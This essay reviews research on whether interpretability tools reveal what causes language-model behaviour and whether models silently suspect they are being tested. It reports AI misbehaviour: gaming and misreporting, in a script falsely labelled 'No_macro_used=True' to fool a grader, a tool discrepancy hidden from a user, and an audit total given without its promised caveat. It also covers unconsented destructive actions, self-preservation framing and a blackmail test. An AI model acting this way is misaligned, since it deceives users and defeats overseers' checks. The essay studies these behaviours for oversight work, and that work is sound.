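In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code included a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were evidently the cause, because Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when Opus renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged.

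The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between, so chance variation in the samples is unlikely to have produced a wrong label. The false claims were plausible, since Opus had thought each one worth testing. After removing vague, confounded and unreproducible cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

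A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. These are the AUROC scores for Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
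| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more calls, covering more tokens per call and restoring the claims they had filtered out. They also had another model optimize the instructions for each tool overnight. Even with these changes, the tools did not improve predictions.

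The baseline scored well below perfect, so the predictions had room to improve. Nobody knows how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

### Why the descriptions did not help

Opus 4.8 used the tools' output. Each tool changed the model's yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but the corrections and new errors roughly canceled out.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, and from this Opus correctly inferred that the added statement would have no effect.

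In another case, the NLA misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and had leaned toward the right answer.

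Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's output for statements of cause in 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but those that Opus requested stated a causal link between the two for only three claims (0.6%). Only 0.02% of individual descriptions stated one. Checking the descriptions for every token raised the share of claims only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason for the low figure.

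Weaker clues were more common. Another judge, which did not know which claims were true, found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the clues mostly repeated what was already apparent from the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001. (Language models did the judging in both analyses, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the results as tentative.)

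Opus also seems to have inferred too much from what the NLA left out. More than 80% of the answers it changed after using the NLA went from "this edit matters" to "this edit doesn't matter". Opus's accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. A missing concept was good evidence in the MiniLM case, but an NLA can easily omit something that matters.

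The way NLAs are trained may explain why they are bad at distinguishing between similar hypotheses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares true descriptions of activations with false ones. A scoring model always scored the true description higher than a description of a different activation. But when the false description was a fluent rewrite of the true one with one, two or four false claims, the true description scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Changing one token of a description turned the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. Training therefore does little to reward an NLA for getting such details right, and "famous streamer" or "default setting" may be one of them.

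### Reading and experimenting

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them. They had a good reason, since editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, and steering the model would have been nearly the same. But the restriction also rules out interventions such as swapping Texas for California, which provide the best evidence for the use claim.

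Relevance patching falls between reading activations and experimenting on the model. It estimates what a small change to the model would do without making the change. Together, Pando and CHIVE suggest that lists of what an activation contains are poor evidence about which part of it matters, and that estimates of effects are better. CHIVE tested no method of this kind, so it is still unknown whether relevance patching would help with CHIVE's claims. Its success in Pando may not carry over to long conversations, where the cause could be a sentence's meaning rather than any particular word.

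### Why planted secrets are easier

The three tools in CHIVE had all helped investigators find planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped because a planted secret stands out. If a model's activations represent "gold" when nothing in the conversation is about gold, an investigator can report that word. But in the animation code, the cause was the parameter names, which were visible along with dozens of other possible causes.

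Pando supports this explanation. Its rules were planted by narrow fine-tuning, as the secrets were, but SAEs and the logit lens didn't help, so planting something in a model is apparently not enough to make these tools useful. Because all ten fields were visible in the prompt, no concept stood out, and the observer had to work out which fields mattered.

Tools may also help weak observers more than strong ones. The auditors that benefited from tools in the secret-keeping experiments were deliberately weak, whereas CHIVE's predictors were among the best models available. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence for this explanation. When they asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book, it was usually more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations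 than reading the text. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which left less for the descriptions to add. Karvonen and colleagues could check this explanation by repeating their test with weaker predictors.

Some planted secrets are also easy to find without a tool. Across 163 of their medical models, Wang and colleagues found that audits without access to the model's internals succeeded more often when the model mentioned its bias more often in writing (a correlation of 0.79). A tool's measured uplift on planted secrets therefore depends partly on how much the chosen models reveal in their writing.

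### What the null result counts against

CHIVE's result is evidence against the added-information claim, but only for questions about whether a given part of the prompt caused a given behavior. It is not evidence against the presence claim, because Gemma may well have represented the parameter names and the range they suggest, and the NLA described both. It is not evidence against the use claim either, because renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the mistake.

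CHIVE also covers only causes that a language model could think of and test by editing a prompt. This probably favors the transcript-only predictor, because Opus 4.6 got its hypotheses from reading the same text. A tool could help most with causes that nobody would guess from the transcript, and CHIVE would be unlikely to find those.

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, co-author Samuel Marks says that he considers the test fair and that the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected them to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hard to run. For example, to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, researchers would need a version of the scene that the model believes is real, which is difficult if the scene gives it a chance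 to kill someone.

A reader suggested that the tools might also have failed because many odd behaviors may be simple habits learned from training data, with little internal reasoning to detect. In one example from the study that fits this explanation well, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning included the claim that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The reader guessed that most such lists in the training data begin with the best show.

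In their post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues accept that more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations. They also note that people often use tools to ask what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior. But such beliefs, including any suspicion in the Kyle case, usually matter because of what they imply about causes. CHIVE gives no direct evidence about that case, but it removes a reason for confidence because the tools failed to help with similar questions whose answers researchers could check.

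Another defense is that interpretability tools are meant to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA this way. In one, a model gave the right answer to a calculation while ignoring a tool that had returned a wrong one. The NLA's explanation was that the model had already worked out the answer itself. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to two older Claude models, without access to activations, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the explanations when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have helped the models guess. Even so, these are weak examples of a tool finding something people would not have thought of.

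### Later tests of the same question

Bazzani and Mossing ran a narrower version of the test. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to work out from an NLA's description whether the square had caused the mistake.

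Scores on this task rose early in the NLA's training and then stopped improving. Letting the NLA read several layers and earlier tokens, and rewarding it for true statements, helped with most other tasks but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This is consistent with CHIVE but does not independently confirm it, because Bazzani trained the NLA that Karvonen and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B.

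The information might instead be in the model but hard for these tools to extract. Karvonen and colleagues looked for signs of this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. A model that could draw on its own internals should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it after the same training, but neither model did.

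*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. In the study, Qwen3.6-27B was trained to play a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model did in its usual role. On five tests, which included detecting lies and flattery, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models with the same training as the observer scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this gap as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the model's weights.

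The oracle scored no better than reading the transcript, which agrees with CHIVE. The evidence for privileged access is less clear. The two larger models did much worse than the outside model that had no special training, so the training may have suited them badly. When the observer and an outside model, GLM-5.3, both reasoned before answering, they scored about the same.

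## Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness without ground truth

Researchers cannot check whether Opus 4.6 suspected that the scene with Kyle was staged in the way they can check a prediction about an edited prompt, by running the prompt. But they expect such suspicion to be more common in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less common when a test looks realistic. They can therefore change these conditions and see whether the tool's readings change as expected.

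### Validation in psychology

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes construct validation, a way to evaluate a test when no available measure is an adequate standard for the trait. The psychologist works out how the trait should relate to things people can observe, then checks whether the test scores show those relationships.

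One way to check a measure without ground truth is to compare groups that should differ on it. Thurstone and Chave checked a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church by comparing churchgoers with people who did not attend. Some people attend without much enthusiasm, so the two groups' scores should overlap, but the questionnaire would have been in serious doubt if the groups had not differed at all. Another way is to induce the state being measured and see whether the scores rise.

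The same result can fit several interpretations. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation. A successful prediction is therefore good evidence only if the rival explanations predict something else, and successful predictions of very different kinds are stronger evidence than several similar ones.

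### Fifty descriptions per transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to test whether an NLA could measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did. A separate grader looked for awareness in the text of the transcript.

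The main difficulty was getting the first grader to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that refer to a task's format or subject. It counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as aware, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 97%. This is good evidence that the grader classifies descriptions as people do, but it does not show that the descriptions are true of the model.

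The first prediction was that the NLA would flag tests more often than ordinary conversations. The tests were seven alignment evaluations, which look for misbehavior, and nine capability evaluations. The ordinary conversations were coding sessions from inside Anthropic and a random sample of traffic that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. As a harder comparison, the researchers added traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, since it can look like an alignment evaluation.

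The NLA flagged few of the ordinary conversations. Among the coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as an approximate noise level and counted the evaluations where the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts. It did so in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model's text never showed awareness. The blackmail evaluation was the only one where more than 5% of the texts showed awareness.

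### How much of this could be noise?

Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, even rare errors matter. Suppose the tool and the grader together produce a false alarm on 1% of descriptions, independently at each token. The share of transcripts flagged by mistake would then be

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or more than 39%. Running the calculation backwards, a rate of 4% per transcript implies a false alarm rate of only about 0.08% per token, or one description in about 1,200.

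The hand grading could not have confirmed a rate this low. Agreement on 97% of 186 descriptions means five or six disagreements, and if 3% of all descriptions were independent false alarms, 78% of transcripts would be flagged. The coding sessions are therefore better evidence that false alarms are rare than the 97% agreement is. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because the tokens in a transcript share a context. In a conversation about designing evaluations, for example, the grader could wrongly flag many descriptions. The false alarm rate per token could then be well above 0.08% without the grader flagging more transcripts.

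The 4% is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the true noise rate could be above the 5% threshold. An evaluation with 50 transcripts would pass the threshold with three flags, one more than the coding sessions had. A rate well above 14% is much better evidence than one that barely passes 5%, but both count equally toward the 10. The noise rate could also differ between subjects, so a rate measured on coding sessions may be wrong for chemistry questions.

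### Steering and more realistic prompts

To test the second prediction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's activations. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 had already produced steering vectors for evaluation awareness by taking the activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracting those on a matched control prompt. The researchers added these vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. On each of six evaluations, the NLA then flagged more transcripts. When they subtracted the vectors, it flagged fewer. This was true even of the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model's text showed no awareness.

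They also reanalyzed transcripts from the audit, in which researchers had subtracted the vectors at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six of the nine, both the NLA and the text showed almost no awareness even without steering, so there was little to reduce. On the other three, both measures fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

The third prediction was that more realistic prompts would lower the readings. Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, one GPQA question gave the results of a chemical analysis and asked which of four lettered compounds they came from. In the rewritten version, a user who had just made the compound in a lab said "Hey" and asked which of the four it was.

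On all eleven evaluations, the NLA flagged rewritten transcripts no more often than the originals. This result is weaker than it sounds, because ties count as successes and some readings were already close to zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that several of the differences were within the noise.

They conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but claim only that the readings rise and fall with the model's belief. A reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also say the rule of flagging a transcript based on any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. They recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

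Even comparisons between evaluations can be misleading, because fifty tokens can cover much of a short answer but only a small part of a long one. If the model's suspicion lasts only one sentence, the NLA is more likely to miss it in a long transcript, so two evaluations could get different readings even if the model was equally suspicious in both.

### When the model writes its suspicion down

The blackmail evaluation, the source of the Kyle transcript, comes closest to providing a known answer, because when a model writes that a scene looks staged, researchers can at least expect its activations to represent that idea around the same point. But on this evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the grader that read the text.

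Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think one reason is that they sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If 30 of a response's 3,000 tokens (1%) express the suspicion, 50 random tokens would include at least one of them only about 39% of the time, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

Whether a random sample of tokens reveals a state depends on where that state is readable. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions of a model with a secret word mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. They also gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a result. In those cases, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Fifty random tokens from a long passage would usually be enough to find a state that is readable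 throughout, like the invention, but could easily miss one that is readable mainly in one place, like the secret word.

But sampling does not fully explain the result, because the NLA's descriptions did not express awareness even at tokens right next to the written suspicion. Cronbach and Meehl list three reasons a prediction can fail: the test does not measure the trait, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. Here, the NLA may be insensitive to the suspicion at the layer it reads. Or the theory may be wrong, and a model can write a suspicion without representing it at nearby tokens in a form the NLA could detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, though they accept that the NLA apparently underestimated awareness on this evaluation.

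Either way, a low reading is poor evidence that the model did not suspect a test. This makes the tool less useful for deciding whether to trust a safety evaluation, since that decision would rest on a low reading. A high reading, as in the Kyle transcript, has a different problem.

### Readings without a belief

A tool could pass all three tests without detecting a belief. The comparison with ordinary use and the realistic rewrites both change the text, so a tool could pass them by only recovering a prompt's wording from the activations and reporting whether it looked like an evaluation. Such a tool would flag more benchmarks than chats, and fewer benchmarks once Claude had rewritten them as chats.

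Some results suggest that this happens. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, the grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware. But recognizing the style of a benchmark is different from believing one is being tested. A tutor may recognize an old exam question without thinking the student who brought it is running an exam. The two flagged coding sessions also fit this explanation, because they were real work but their text was about evaluations.

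A tool that only recovered the prompt would fail the steering test, because steering does not change the prompt. However, the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could have passed by describing the added vectors. NLAs have some ability to do this, which Bazzani and Mossing measure by adding directions for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B and checking whether the descriptions mention those concepts.

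The three tests together are still better evidence than any one of them. They suggest that the NLA's mentions of testing are probably related to the activations, and they support the presence claim for some representation of testing. But a tool that reported anything related to testing in an activation, whether it came from the prompt's wording or an added vector, would pass all three. The results therefore do not show that the model represented its own situation as a test.

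*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes claims about the input text, claims about what an activation contains, and claims about the model's whole process, such as what it intends. It argues that a tool can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims the transcript does not settle. The transcript usually settles whether a prompt looks like a benchmark, so a tool that detects this adds little for a good reader.

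### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is a language model that sees only the text. It could read each transcript up to the same 50 tokens and write descriptions in the style of the NLA's, and the same grader could judge them. If its readings rose and fell as the NLA's do, the comparison with ordinary use and the rewrites would provide no evidence for the added-information claim.

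Researchers could also separate a prompt's purpose from its format, as Devbunova did for probes, by including real requests that look like benchmarks and tests that look like chats. A suitable control for the rewrites would change just as much of the wording without making the prompt more realistic. If the control also lowered the readings, realism would not be the cause.

One control for steering is to add a vector of the same length for an unrelated idea, which should not affect the readings. Another is to add the evaluation vector only while the model processes the prompt, then apply the NLA to the response. The response's activations would not contain the added vector itself, so anything about testing in the NLA's output would have to come from the model's own processing of that vector.

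*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) kept the text the same without steering by applying a verbalizer trained on an ordinary model to three fine-tuned copies, each hiding a different word. The copies processed the same user message, but the verbalizer's descriptions gave a different answer for each, so it could not have been working from the text alone. Researchers could adapt this method to evaluation awareness by training one copy of a model to treat a prompt as a test and another to treat the same prompt as a real request. An NLA that measured awareness should give different readings for the two.

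The use claim needs evidence about behavior, which none of the three tests provides. Researchers could start with a simple check of whether the model behaves better in flagged transcripts than in unflagged transcripts of the same evaluation. This would not prove that suspicion caused any difference, since the flagged prompts might differ in other ways, but it would show whether the readings predict anything that matters for safety. Researchers could then check whether a rewrite that lowers the readings also changes the model's behavior.

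### Asking the model instead

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a follow-up question might also track the model's belief, but the model might make new inferences or reply dishonestly when asked. They think the NLA may avoid both problems. They speculate that it is less able to make new inferences because it receives only one activation at a time. They also think it may report honestly even when the target model would not, because training rewards descriptions that capture the activation.

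These reasons are plausible, but both depend on the NLA describing only what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede elsewhere that the verbalizer could in principle infer more than that. The second reason is strongest for a model that deceives strategically and weaker for one that would answer a plain question truthfully.

They did not compare the two methods, though doing so would be easy. Researchers could ask the follow-up question at the end of every transcript and check whether the answers vary with the conditions as the NLA's readings do. Asking the question would also take much less compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or about 25,000 tokens for 50 descriptions per transcript.

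### Do representation, statements and behavior go together?

Two studies of open models, from June and August 2026, examined how closely these measures agree. In the August study, Heidari and colleagues compared what six models represented with what they wrote, prompt by prompt. They tested whether their probe, built from matched pairs of prompts, could distinguish MASK prompts from real user messages. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but below chance at some layers.

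They then had each model respond to 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of every model's responses got a 0.

The probe's scores hardly predicted these ratings, though they should have if models tend to write about tests when they represent them strongly. The strongest rank correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe. Reading the probe at the end of the response instead of before it did not help.

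Heidari and colleagues report mutual information below 0.04 nats between the probe's scores and the ratings, but this is only weak evidence that representation and writing are unrelated. The probe had separated tests from chats, but here every prompt was a test, so it had to separate more suspicious cases from less suspicious ones. The ratings also varied very little, and even for a perfect probe, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the ratings. From the distributions they report, that entropy was about 0.24 nats for Olmo3-32B, which showed awareness most often, and only 0.014 nats for Nemotron3-49B.

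The probe also worked to some extent on Olmo base models, which were trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. This suggests that the probe partly detects the type of text in the prompt rather than a belief the model holds about its own situation.

Steering toward "evaluation" made models write about tests more, raising the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. But the steering vector came from prompts with phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so it may only have made evaluators a more likely topic. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the models behaved more safely.

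The June study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured behavior and compared up to 37 models with one another instead of comparing prompts within each model. When the models judged whether conversations were tests or real use, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate purpose from format, the best score was only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance.

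Probes did much better than the models' own answers when researchers reworded questions that ask a model to judge whether it is under its developer's oversight. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes could therefore still detect the information when the model's answers no longer reflected it. However, the rewording preserved each question's meaning, so the probes could have relied on differences in subject matter between the two groups of questions.

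The researchers then correlated six measures of awareness across the models, including the models' own judgments, the probes and the effect of framing on harmful requests. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. With about 34 models, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate relationships. Still, the correlation between the probes and the models' own judgments was −0.11, which gives no sign that the two measure the same thing.

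Models that were better at recognizing tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (correlation −0.79). This was the only significant correlation, and it was almost as strong after accounting for model size, so size does not explain it. One might have expected the opposite if recognizing a test made models behave better.

The effects of framing are also hard to attribute to awareness. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt included a statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it included a statement that the situation was real. Both statements may just make models more cautious, so the first drop doesn't show that models behave better because they know they are being tested.

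In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering toward "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Random vectors of matching size had no such effect, which is good evidence that the direction influences behavior. But steering toward "evaluation" made this model less safe, whereas mentioning a grader made models safer on average.

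## Case studies in frontier models

In a case study, such as the reading of the Kyle transcript, researchers notice something odd in one or a few transcripts from a production model (one that a company is preparing for customers). They apply a tool to find out what was going on inside the model, then look for other evidence that the tool is right. Because nobody planted the behavior, case studies avoid the main objection to model organisms, but they also leave researchers without a known answer to check the tool against.

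One good case can establish that something happens. If Opus 4.6 suspected even once that it was being tested but didn't write that down, then a model's silence about testing does not prove that it suspects nothing. A case can also produce a hypothesis worth testing. But it cannot show how often something happens, because researchers picked the transcript for being striking. It also cannot show how reliable the tool is, because that depends on all the times the tool was wrong or found nothing. And it provides little evidence about whether anyone needed the tool, unless someone else tries to explain the same transcript without it.

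The value of the other evidence depends on whether it would have come out differently if the tool had been wrong. Suppose researchers think a reading has a 30% chance of being right, and they run a check that succeeds 90% of the time when a reading is right. If the check also succeeds half the time when a reading is wrong, a success raises the chance to only 44%. If it succeeds only 5% of the time when a reading is wrong, a success raises the chance to 89%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe four cases from Anthropic's work on its 2026 models, and the checks behind them differ a great deal in how likely they were to succeed if the reading was wrong.

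### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggests that the word was not the trigger. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

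They then took five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. Mentions of the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak cues that the user's first language was not English.

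This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this.

This is the most independent check in the four cases, because the faulty examples are in the dataset regardless of what the NLA's verbalizer outputs. But large datasets contain many kinds of errors, so someone who looks for a particular error may find it even if it did not cause the behavior. A more decisive test would be to remove the examples, retrain the model and see whether the Russian replies stop.

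The data are also better evidence about the cause of the replies than about the model's beliefs. A model could learn from such examples to answer certain English prompts in Russian without representing anything about the user. The verbalizer may also have learned from the same examples to associate these prompts with Russian. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from versions of Claude that have already gone through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, and the researchers suspected that the fault arose at this stage. Counting the languages mentioned in the descriptions for similar prompts that the model answered in English would help to show whether the descriptions track the switch in language or just the prompt.

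Probably no one needed an NLA to find the problem. An engineer who hears that a model answers English prompts in Russian could reasonably start by using ordinary language-detection software to search the training data for prompts paired with responses in a different language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue more narrowly for the NLA, saying that they would not have known what to ask an activation oracle. If they had asked one directly whether the model thought the user was Russian, its answer could have been a guess, whereas the NLA's output mentioned Russian without any such question. That is a good reason to prefer NLAs to oracles for this kind of work.

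### A wrong answer that the model kept writing

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 as the answer to a math problem but kept writing 48. It seemed increasingly frustrated as it tried to correct itself. The researchers call this answer thrashing. The transcript clearly shows the conflict, so only its cause is unknown.

The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized math problems with wrong answers attached, and they used an NLA to investigate. They present the result as another example of tracing an odd behavior back to training data. The NLA did not suggest the hypothesis, but forming it before reading the NLA's descriptions had an advantage, because the descriptions might not have fit it, whereas they are bound to fit a hypothesis drawn from them.

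A description that mentions 48 just before the model writes it is weak evidence of memorization, because a model about to write 48 will probably represent that number, whatever the reason. A mention before the model has calculated anything would be stronger evidence. Finding this exact problem in the training data with 48 as its answer would be stronger still, and is the same kind of check as finding the mismatched languages.

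Researchers could also run an easy test that needs no access to the model's internals. Because 48 is twice 24, the model might have been leaving out a division by two. If researchers changed the numbers so that the right answer became 30, a model repeating a memorized answer might still write 48, while one leaving out the division would write 60.

### A tool result that the model ignored

The third case began when Anthropic's automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its software tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Its system prompt included a notice that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

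The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before it called the tool, then went back to that number afterward. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result.

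This is good evidence that the model calculated 491 early and used it. An attribution graph doesn't rely on a language model that could invent a plausible explanation, and it estimates effects instead of just listing what the activations contain. But it is less independent evidence than the training data, because it analyzes the same network doing the same computation. Since the graph only estimates effects, a more direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then answers 492.

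A reader could have worked out much of this from the transcript. The tool returned a wrong answer and the model gave the right one, so the right answer must have come from the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models usually offered this explanation without seeing any activations. Researchers could test this explanation by asking for a calculation that the model cannot do on its own. If the model's own answer overrides the tool's, the model should then report whatever the tool returns.

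It is harder to tell whether the model meant to deceive the user. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to mislead anyone. The attribution graph provides no evidence about this. The inference depends on the lack of such descriptions at earlier tokens, but in the blackmail evaluation, the same kind of tool produced no mention of a suspicion even right next to where it was written.

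### A false label in a script

The last case is potentially the most serious. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It wrote a script that used macros and defined a variable at the top, "No_macro_used=True". In the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model had written none of this reasoning.

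Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they corroborated each of their case studies with independent methods. For this one, the support comes from the experiment in which an edited description made Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers. That experiment suggests that a Claude model can act on a reward it never mentions, but it does not test the script case, because it used a different model and a prompt that stated the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in one place that the descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader, but in another that they "observed" such reasoning. Anthropic's plain-language account is just as confident about a case of cheating by the same model, where it says NLAs "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

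Anyone who reads the script can see that the label is false and might guess that it was there to fool a checker, but they cannot tell whether the model intended this. The label is at the top of the script, so the model may have written it in good faith and used a macro later. An interpretability tool could help distinguish these two intentions, since both would produce the same text.

Researchers could partly answer this by having the model write the script many times. If the label appeared just as often in scripts without macros, the model would seem to be restating the instructions out of habit. If it appeared mainly in scripts that broke the rule, an attempt to mislead would be more likely. Researchers could then compare the NLA's descriptions of the honest and dishonest scripts to see whether only those of the dishonest ones mention misleading a grader.

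### Internal findings in system cards

Findings like these now appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about the abilities and risks of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a larger search. A Claude model with access to an NLA was instructed to search transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for internal representations that contradicted the target model's stated reasoning or contained more than its visible behavior showed. The Claude model then sorted the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result.

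According to the six main themes, Opus 5 represented tasks as having a grader or a hidden test, and it detected attempts to manipulate it, though its output did not always mention them. It also detected when its actions were destructive or went beyond the request, and when it was making up facts. It represented writing notes for its future sessions as self-preservation. When it took destructive actions the user had not agreed to, it represented the user as having agreed.

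In one example, an expense audit, the model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA's output included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt did not mention a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without the note.

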